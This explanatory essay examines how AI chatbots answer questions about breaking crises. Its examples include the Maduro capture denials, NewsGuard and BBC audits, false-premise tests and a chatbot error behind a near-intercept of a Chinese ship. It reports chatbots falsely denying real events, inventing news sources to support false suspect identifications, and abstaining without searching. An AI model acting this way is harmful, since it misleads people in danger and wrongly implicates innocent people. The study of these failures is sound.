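# When an AI assistant should refuse to guess about an unfolding crisis

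## What people ask during a crisis and how an assistant can answer

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini yes-or-no questions about wars, attacks and power cuts while the facts are still coming in. Each assistant runs on a large language model, which is trained on a vast body of text, and most can also search the web. The assistant can say yes or no, give a probability, or decline to guess, and any of these responses can leave the person worse off.

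On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and President Trump announced it that morning. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why it had happened. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, rejected the premise of the question and added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Gemini reported the capture with sources. Claude balked at first, then searched the web and confirmed it. Answering why the raid had happened required first establishing whether it had, and two of the four products got that wrong.

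Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, meaning its training data contained nothing from after that date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a similar explanation in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, saying that a pure language model is stuck at the time of its training.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. It put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January and got the right answer from a web search, as it reported in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The centre concluded that old training data could not fully explain the earlier failure, and that the fault lay in how the product decides when to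 search.

One repeat of one question is weak evidence. Marcus also found the problem gone a couple of hours after Wired's test and guessed that OpenAI had patched it by hand. Outsiders can't distinguish a patch from a better search decision, but a third test makes a complete patch unlikely. In Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published on the evening of 5 January, a reporter described asking ChatGPT whether Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT cited news articles but still treated the capture as speculation. Asked later in the same test about the legality of the raid, it denied that Trump was the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. So ChatGPT was right about the event for one user and wrong for another at about the same time, which is what erratic search decisions would produce.

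The Tow Center also objected to the phrase "expected behavior" because it leaves users to guess when ChatGPT has answered without searching. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search depending on the question, so CJR argued that failing to search on a plain question about the news is a product defect. The objection seems sound, because the training cutoff explains the content of the wrong answer, but ChatGPT had a search tool that could have prevented it.

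### How a model with a search tool comes to deny the news

In all the training text for ChatGPT's model, Maduro governed Venezuela and no American raid had taken place. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, warn that a model can blend such outdated facts into its reasoning when nobody accounts for the training cutoff. Developers have shortened the gap between a model's cutoff and its use. The instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, put that model's cutoff at the end of June. But even with a two-month gap, the training data contains nothing about an event that happened this morning. The stated cutoff is also inexact, since a model's actual knowledge can run a few months past it, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

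The assistant then decides whether to search. Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so most products do not search for every question. In *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "may" search when a question would benefit from current information. Models vary widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models, and GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825.

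Part of the difference in how often models search comes from the developer's written instructions about when to search. When the team swapped these instructions between two OpenAI models, o4-mini's searches fell from 634 to 478, while GPT-5.3-chat's rose only from 140 to 169. The model's own tendency therefore affects how often it searches more than the instructions do. More searching doesn't always help, either. On the prompts where each model had chosen to search, the search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score but slightly lowered Claude's.

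The wording of a question also affects how well an assistant answers it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. They scored each model from −1 to 1, giving credit for searching and then answering correctly and a penalty for not searching. The two models that searched most selectively, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, scored 0.83 to 0.85 when the question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57 to 0.58 when it did not. These are small, older models and each question was run only once, so the exact figures will not carry over to current products. Still, a frightened person is quite likely to leave out any such cue and ask, for example, "Has Maduro been captured?"

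An assistant can also mishandle a question for reasons unrelated to its content. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it.

If no search runs, the model answers from memory and can treat the absence of an event from its training text as evidence that the event did not occur. Gemini 3 made this mistake about the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model offline in 2025, it refused to accept the year and accused him of trickery until it could search.

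Developers sometimes correct such errors one fact at a time in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The programmer Simon Willison explained that Anthropic had to state in Claude 4.6's system prompt that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison (2026) later quoted a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about a government order that had suspended two other Claude models that June, with an instruction not to deny the suspension. A developer can only write such a notice after hearing the news, so the method fails in the first hours of a crisis.

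Anthropic's more general remedy is a rule that Claude Fable 5.1 "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after its cutoff that it cannot verify without search. That rule would have prevented the Maduro denial. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only a version for some chats with search turned off, so the rule's wording when search is available is unknown.

An assistant can give an outdated answer even after searching. For *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Chriss's successor had taken over on 1 March. Across seven model set-ups, answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the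 time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

An assistant that finds the right page can still answer wrongly, because old and new versions of a fact appear side by side online. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions whose answers change. Search raised the accuracy of the best model, GPT-5.4, from 48.6% to 70.1%. When the two leading systems still failed, they had usually retrieved the evidence they needed but were misled by conflicting material. Choosing the newest page does not solve this, since it may concern a different place or repeat a false claim, and an assistant will find many pages of both kinds in the first hours of a crisis.

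### The questions, and what could settle them

Settling a question means determining its true answer, using stated criteria, by a stated date. People can settle some kinds of questions sooner than others.

The simplest kind of question is whether something has happened, as in Republic World's "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?" An announcement from someone in a position to know is strong evidence, and independent confirmation makes it stronger. In Maduro's case, the announcement came in the morning, and CBS News confirmed his arrival at a federal jail in Brooklyn that evening.

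A lot of unreliable evidence circulated in the hours in between. A fake video of soldiers leading Maduro off an aircraft appeared at about 6:30 a.m. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some of the viral photographs to Google's AI tools, when the US government had released no official picture of him in custody. The capture was real, so an assistant that spotted the forgeries and concluded that nothing had happened would have been wrong.

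A firm "no" is usually harder to establish than a "yes", because it requires a record that would have shown the event if it had occurred. Such a record existed in June 2025, when social media posts claimed that cargo planes had secretly flown from China to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked up the flight numbers in a flight tracker's history and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Combat claims can rarely be checked against a public record like this. For example, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* included the question of whether Iran's air defences had intercepted any F-35s in the first strikes of 28 February. The armed forces on each side hold most of the evidence and have reasons to distort it, so an outsider may wait months for a settled answer.

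An answer to "Is it still going on?" can go out of date within hours. An airport's operator can say at once whether the airport is still closed, but a notice posted at nine may be wrong by noon and will still turn up in a search. Perplexity relied on outdated evidence in this way when it said that Maduro remained president.

A forecast question, such as "Will the two governments sign a ceasefire by Friday?", can be answered yes as soon as they sign, but can't be answered no until Friday is over. Until then, no search can settle the question, and a model that keeps searching for the answer wastes effort, a failure that *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) documents. A search can still find evidence for estimating a probability, but the question needs a date and a definite event. Republic World also asked whether the capture was "the beginning of a US takeover of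 Venezuela", and ChatGPT answered "Not yet in the strict sense". Nobody could mark that answer right or wrong, because the question doesn't define a takeover or set a deadline.

Who caused an event often remains unknown long after the event itself is confirmed. If a user asks whether a foreign government caused a blackout, there may be no good answer for weeks while engineers and investigators examine the equipment, and governments may keep what they learn secret. A group may claim responsibility sooner, but groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out. Because the blackout itself is certain, an assistant may be too confident about who caused it.

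People also ask whether they are safe, as in "Is it safe to stay in my flat tonight?" Later events can't settle this question, because the risk may have been too high even if the night passes quietly. The answer depends on where the person is, what happens in the next few hours, and how much danger they are willing to accept. An assistant can separate out the parts that do have answers. One is whether an evacuation order is in force for that district now, for which there is an official source. Another is whether a strike will hit the district before morning, which calls for a forecast.

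### The answers, and how they go wrong

Suppose someone asks whether a missile has hit the harbour bridge. An assistant can respond in four ways.

| Answer | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Yes or no, without a stated probability | "No, the bridge is intact." |
| Probability | A number for how likely "yes" is | "About 30%. Two posts claim a hit, and nobody has confirmed it." |
| Abstention with a report | No yes, no or probability, but an account of what is known | "I can't tell yet. Two posts claim a hit. The port authority last reported at 14:10 and mentioned no damage." |
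| Bare refusal | An abstention that reports nothing about the evidence | "I can't comment on ongoing events." |

An assistant that commits to an answer can make two errors. A false denial is wrongly saying that something did not or will not happen, as ChatGPT did in its answer about Maduro. A false alarm is wrongly saying that something happened or will happen. Telling someone in June 2025 that those cargo planes had flown to Iran would have been a false alarm.

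CJR called Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025. That description is generous, since the date applied to the claim that Maduro was still president, but the denial of the invasion had no date. The answer also suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation, which could lead them to distrust accurate reports they had already seen.

Abstaining avoids both errors, but an assistant can abstain too early. Pathirage and Srijomkwan counted it as a failure when a model with a search tool abstained without using it. Mistral Small did not search on 152 of 191 news questions, and it abstained on 90 of those 152. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. One search would probably have produced a correct answer to most of those 90 questions. The test instructions discouraged needless searching, which may have made the model search less often. If an assistant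 has searched and the evidence is still inconclusive, the best answer depends on how likely each error is and how much it would harm the person asking.

A probability cannot be a false denial or a false alarm in the way a yes-or-no answer can. If an assistant gives a 30% chance that a missile hit a bridge, and it did, that one result does not show that 30% was a bad estimate. Probabilities should be judged by their calibration, meaning how closely they match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated assistant answers "30%" to 200 questions, the correct answer to about 60 of them should turn out to be yes.

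An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose one in ten rumours of a president's capture is true. An assistant that answered "10%" to every such rumour would be perfectly calibrated, but on 3 January it would have given the same answer before and after the White House announcement. Calibration can also be measured only on questions that are eventually settled. The ceasefire question can be scored on Friday night, but "Am I safe?" can be scored only if the assistant first turns it into a prediction that can prove true or false.

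## How assistants answer these questions now

In August 2024 NewsGuard tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims that were spreading in the news, and they declined to answer 31% of its prompts. A year later they declined none, but the share of responses that repeated a false claim had risen from 18% to 35%. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard called this "a structural tradeoff". It said that chatbots gained web search, stopped declining, and began to repeat what they found on unreliable sites.

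If NewsGuard is right, a developer could remove many of these errors by letting the assistant refuse more often. But NewsGuard's other monthly figures support that idea less than its figures for the two Augusts do, and its prompts are harsher than the questions most people ask.

### How NewsGuard builds its test

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts pick ten claims from its catalogue of claims it has debunked and write three prompts about each, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. The first is a neutral question. The second is a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true and asks for details. The third is written as if by a "malign actor" who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation, and it sometimes includes instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot gets all 30 prompts, and the analysts sort its responses into debunks, non-responses and misinformation.

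The misinformation category includes responses that repeat the claim but urge caution. A reply such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" counts as a non-response.

Since a third of the prompts are attempts at misuse, 35% is not the error rate a worried person asking a sincere question would face. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but averaging the three kinds of prompt hides the result for the neutral ones.

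All ten claims in the audit are false, so a chatbot that answered no to everything would get a perfect score. The audit can't detect when a chatbot denies a true event, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture.

### Did refusing less cause the extra errors?

NewsGuard published results for other months too. These are its rounded figures for the share of responses in each category:

| Audit | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks |
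|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

August 2024, the starting point of the comparison, was an unusually good month. NewsGuard had found false claims in 30% of responses in its first audit, a month earlier, and about as many non-responses. The rise to 35% looks modest when measured from July 2024.

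Chatbots' non-response and false-claim rates also don't consistently trade off against each other. NewsGuard found that non-responses fell by almost eleven percentage points between August and September 2024 with no increase in false claims. The chatbots debunked more claims instead. In October, non-responses rose slightly and false claims also rose.

The biggest jump came between July and August 2025, when the share of responses containing false claims rose from 20% to 35%. NewsGuard counted only 5% of responses as non-responses in July, so the end of refusals can account for at most five of those fifteen points. The choice of claims probably explains much of the rest. NewsGuard picks new claims for each audit, and each one accounts for a tenth of the responses, so a single convincing hoax can shift the total by several points.

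Results for individual chatbots show the same pattern. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 46.67% of its responses a year later. Perplexity had refused nothing in 2024, so fewer refusals cannot explain its increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% and Claude's did not change. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Gemini's increase amounts to three more answers that repeated false claims.

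Answering more often also produced more correct answers. Debunks rose from 51% to 65% between the two Augusts. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that the fail rate had dropped from 49% to 35% by its earlier measure, which also counted non-responses as failures, but it still put "average fail rate doubles" at the top of the release. Whether users ended up better off depends on how much more a false answer harms them than no answer, which NewsGuard did not estimate.

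NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells testing to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them, and it calls a chatbot that avoids news prompts "an incomplete product". It has also launched its own news chatbot, which would cost $6 a month, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. To promote the chatbot, NewsGuard cites more than a year of monthly reviews in which the leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". But 35% was the result for a single month, the highest in the table.

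By January 2026 the rate had fallen to a little over 28% across 11 chatbots, about where it had been in June 2025, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). Claims about a war may be harder for chatbots than the usual mixture of topics. In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on ten false claims about the Iran war. Le Chat repeated them in 50% of its English responses and 56.6% of its French ones, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. Its rate on the mixed claims of August 2025 was 37%.

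### A yes-or-no question in the middle of a war

The June 2025 audit included a question much like those people ask in a crisis. Six days after the first posts about secret Chinese cargo flights to Iran, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed that China had sent planes with military aid. Six repeated the claim as fact (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). Perplexity and Grok also confirmed it from their own accounts on X.

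NewsGuard usually blames such errors on propaganda sites, but the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian outlet News.com.au had both carried this story. An assistant that trusted only established newspapers could have made the same mistake. NewsGuard confirmed that the story was false by writing to the flight-tracking company, and Talbot and Olson point out that a chatbot can't contact anyone. It can read a company's website, though, and Cargolux, the airline whose flight route appeared in the posts, posted a notice denying that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. If the notice was online when NewsGuard asked its question, a search for the airline's response could have found it.

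Many people relied on chatbots during the war. NPR (2025) reported that the Digital Forensic Research Lab had analysed over 100,000 posts from the first three days in which X users asked Grok about the war.

### How accurate assistants are on the day's news

Most questions about the news concern real events, not hoaxes. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well assistants handle such questions on the day of publication. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they took that day's articles from six regional BBC services and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. Six chatbots, all with web search switched on, each answered 2,100 questions.

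Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% of the questions correctly, just ahead of Grok 4 at 95.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Without search, the models' scores on the North American questions fell to between 51% and 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Even without news, then, a model can often pick out the most plausible story, which helps it in a quiz but can mislead it when something implausible has happened.

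Multiple-choice questions raise the models' scores because the models can eliminate wrong options. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions in both formats, and overall accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. The graders marked "I could not find" as wrong, so the lower score counts honest admissions of failure as errors alongside wrong answers, though the two have very different consequences for a user in danger.

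Most of the errors happened while the chatbots were looking for a source. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors in the main test. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had found an article on the right topic but with different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3.3%.

One of their examples is the flooding that forced an evacuation of the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. BBC Arabic reported around 180,000 evacuees. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000 and gave that number in its answer, then selected "10,000 people" because 50,000 was not an option. Evacuation totals grow as a disaster goes on, so the 50,000 figure may have been right when it was published.

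The share of retrieval errors partly reflects how the team built the test. Each question asks for a detail from one BBC article, so a respectable figure from elsewhere can count as wrong. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, and GPT-5 was marked wrong for citing another site's 10%. The three models that sorted the errors all agreed in only 54.5% of cases. Models also choose their own search terms and sources, so a retrieval failure may still be a failure of judgment. But misreading was rare enough that better searching looks like the most promising improvement.

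In 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. The share was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 21.2%. This kind of error matters in a crisis because an assistant could search, find the announcement of a president's capture and still treat it as false.

Accuracy also varied by language, from 79% for Hindi to between 89% and 91% for the other five services. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English-language pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for those questions. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the people closest to a disaster could get the worst answers, because the first reports are usually local and in the local language.

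### Questions that take something false for granted

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and one of their readers might ask an assistant why Ukraine bombed the monastery.

Suzgun and colleagues created questions of this kind by changing one detail in a real news story, such as the person who had died. They gave four chatbots 100 of these questions each and added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer", as the correct answer. They also checked whether each chatbot's reasoning identified the changed detail as false. The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

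| Chatbot | Chose the right option | Pointed out the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

In one question, the team wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but the man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 supplied the son's full name without mentioning that he was alive. Grok 4 did better with a true premise. When asked about the cancer diagnosis of James Van Der Beek, an actor who had just died, it answered correctly and added that a recent source confirmed the death.

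Claude often noticed the problem but still chose one of the ordinary options. The scoring counts this as a plain failure, but a user who reads the whole reply at least gets a warning. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study by two of the researchers, describes spotting a false premise and choosing the right answer as distinct capabilities. The study covered only four models and four days of English-language news, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the drop.

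A developer who read only these results might train an assistant to distrust its users' premises. The danger is that the assistant would reject true ones, as two chatbots did when Wired asked them about Maduro. An assistant has to check a surprising premise, because it could be true or false.

### Tests by journalists and fact-checkers

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on claims just before publishing its own articles about those claims. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and sent it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

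Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT matched the same video to a fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. After Full Fact published an article about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to him but then falsely claimed that he was not the mayor.

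OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact had used the companies' APIs, which let programmers send questions to a model, and OpenAI replied that this was not the normal ChatGPT experience. It also complained that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This criticism seems fair, because a model that can't open the link may be guessing what the image shows.

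Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to the latest generation, made errors too. Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checking articles were already online, and Full Fact had already seen several chatbots correct themselves by citing those articles. Such articles are not yet available to people who ask during the first hours of an event.

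NPR and NewsGuard found more encouraging results in the summer of 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, they wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

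NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a page of search results as a failure when the only relevant links repeated the false story, and by that standard the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. The comparison is useful because a person whose assistant refuses to answer will probably turn to a search engine next.

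The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader audit in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ordinary questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. The assistants refused only 0.5% of the questions. Suzgun and colleagues cite a figure of 51% for answers with significant problems, which comes from an earlier, smaller study by the BBC alone.

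### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes only from how similar results are presented. NPR reported that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" even though they failed to debunk about a quarter of the false stories. NewsGuard found a false-claim rate of a little over a quarter in January 2026 and presented chatbots as unreliable. NPR was comparing chatbots with search engines, while NewsGuard was comparing them with a chatbot that never repeats a falsehood.

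Reported error rates depend on what counts as an error. NPR judged the gist of each response and did not check every sentence. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. When it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of those answers failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The BBC and EBU's two figures, 45% and 20%, also differ because they use different definitions of an error.

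The timing of a test matters at least as much. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and Full Fact asked its questions before publishing its own article. Some of the stories in NPR's test had been circulating since December 2025, so by mid-July a chatbot could often find an article that debunked them. The results from NewsGuard and Full Fact are therefore a better guide to the first hours of a crisis, even though both used conditions that make chatbots look bad.

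The averages also depend on which products are tested. NPR did not test the two worst performers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Inflection's Pi, at 57%, and Perplexity, at 47%.

The audits also treat abstention differently. Suppose an assistant searches, reports what it found and adds that it can't tell yet whether the claim is true:

| Test | Likely mark for "I can't tell yet" |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Non-response, which counts as a failure in the broader fail rate |
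| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | Wrong, because no option allows it |
| Suzgun and colleagues, free response | Wrong |
| Suzgun and colleagues, false premises | Right |
| NPR | Not a debunk, because the reply must open with a direct answer |

These marks make sense for the test questions, because the question writers already knew the answers and a better-informed assistant could have known them too. But during a real crisis some questions have no available answer, and none of these audits was designed to include such questions. The audits show that assistants now seldom decline to answer questions about the news, but not whether they decline when they should. None of the audits included a request for a probability.

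### What developers ask of their assistants

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first edition of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. That edition ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it can't be used to calculate how sure a model must be before it answers.

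In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant to express uncertainty whenever this would affect what the user does, and to take particular care when the stakes are high. It also said to avoid percentages unless the user asks for them or the subject is technical. Under that rule, someone who asks ChatGPT whether a missile has hit the bridge should hear "probably not" and would have to ask for a number to get one.

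When NPR asked OpenAI about its test, the company pointed to a different passage of the Model Spec, about "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and the positions with the strongest scientific support. That guidance works well for questions about vaccines but is less helpful for an event an hour old, when there may be no reliable source yet.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, which means admitting uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and sounding neither more nor less confident than it is. Giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone counts as a breach of honesty, but Claude may openly decline to answer. To follow both rules, Claude could say "I can't tell yet, and here is what the port authority has reported" instead of only remarking on how complex the situation is.

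The system prompts contain more specific instructions about recent events. Suzgun and colleagues compared the prompts that Anthropic and xAI had made public. Anthropic told Claude that it "often can't know either way" about events after its cutoff, and that it should admit this and direct the user to web search. xAI told Grok that its knowledge was "continuously updated" and had no strict cutoff. OpenAI and Google published no equivalent for GPT-5 or Gemini. Anthropic later went further, telling Claude Fable 5.1 to neither confirm nor deny what it can't verify.

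xAI's description of Grok is accurate only while search is working. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 made 0.8 errors a day on 25 North American questions with search and 12.2 without it. A model that believes its knowledge is always current has little reason to warn anyone when a search fails. The team used Grok's API, where the public prompt may not apply, so the experiment doesn't show what the prompt itself does.

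GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises, and most of its answers to those questions were of the kind that OpenAI had ranked last or next to last. Claude came closer to following its developer's rules. It had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, at 10%, and it pointed out most of the false premises. But it often gave reasons to doubt an answer and then chose that answer anyway. Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed, but NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned media more often when it failed to debunk a story.

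This doesn't prove that written rules have little effect, because the products also differ in their training data, search systems and sources. Suzgun and colleagues warn against crediting or blaming the prompts for differences between the products.

An assistant can also follow a rule about uncertainty without helping the user much. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI presented the false story as a French magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR counted the response as a failure. NewsGuard's audits put hedged and confident repetitions of a falsehood in the same category, so their results don't measure how often assistants at least expressed the doubt that their developers ask for.

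## What a wrong answer and a refusal cost the user

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

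### How a chatbot's mistake reached the military

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how CNN's sources say the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. Next, the analyst had AI rewrite the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the mistake look like routine work.

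CNN spoke to four people familiar with the episode. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. One anonymous source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the second remark is that person's opinion. Nobody boarded the ship, so we can only guess how China would have responded.

The whole story rests on CNN's four sources, and a lot is still unknown. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was headed, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* points out that the chatbot could have been a commercial or a government product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. Three senators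 have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

Schuler's and TechSpot's accounts don't give the chatbot's wording either. The chatbot may have stated the cargo as fact, or it may have hedged and AI dropped the hedge when rewriting the answer as a report. The difference matters to a developer because a stated probability helps only if it reaches the person who acts on the answer.

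If the chatbot had said that the intelligence didn't identify the cargo, the analyst would have had to go back to the evidence, the check that eventually exposed the mistake. This would have taken some time, but the delay would have mattered only if the ship really was carrying nuclear components and was about to deliver them.

TechSpot reports that analysts face growing pressure to put out reports faster with AI, so a failure to check may not be entirely their fault. People also check less than they think they will. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, had found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Some relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Developers therefore probably shouldn't assume that users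 will verify an important answer.

### People whom chatbots misidentified

A wrong answer often harms someone other than the person who asked. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. While the killer was still at large, a rumour spread that the suspect was a Utah Democrat named Michael Mallinson, and X users asked Grok whether it was true. Grok replied that he was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported this. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto at the time, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025).

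AI assistants also falsely denied the killing. A day after doctors had pronounced Kirk dead, Perplexity's account on X said that he was still alive. Grok described the video of the shooting as satire. Google's AI summary falsely said that a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies had listed Kirk, and pro-Kremlin sources cited the summary as proof. Google told NewsGuard that the summary had violated its policies and that the vast majority of searches on the topic returned accurate responses. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) classed the episode as an incident in which harm had occurred, citing the confusion and the damage to innocent people's reputations.

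Grok made similar mistakes three months later, after gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A shop owner, Ahmed al Ahmed, tackled one of the attackers and took his weapon. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reports that Grok repeatedly misidentified him. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok identified him in one picture as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and described the verified clip of the struggle as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree.

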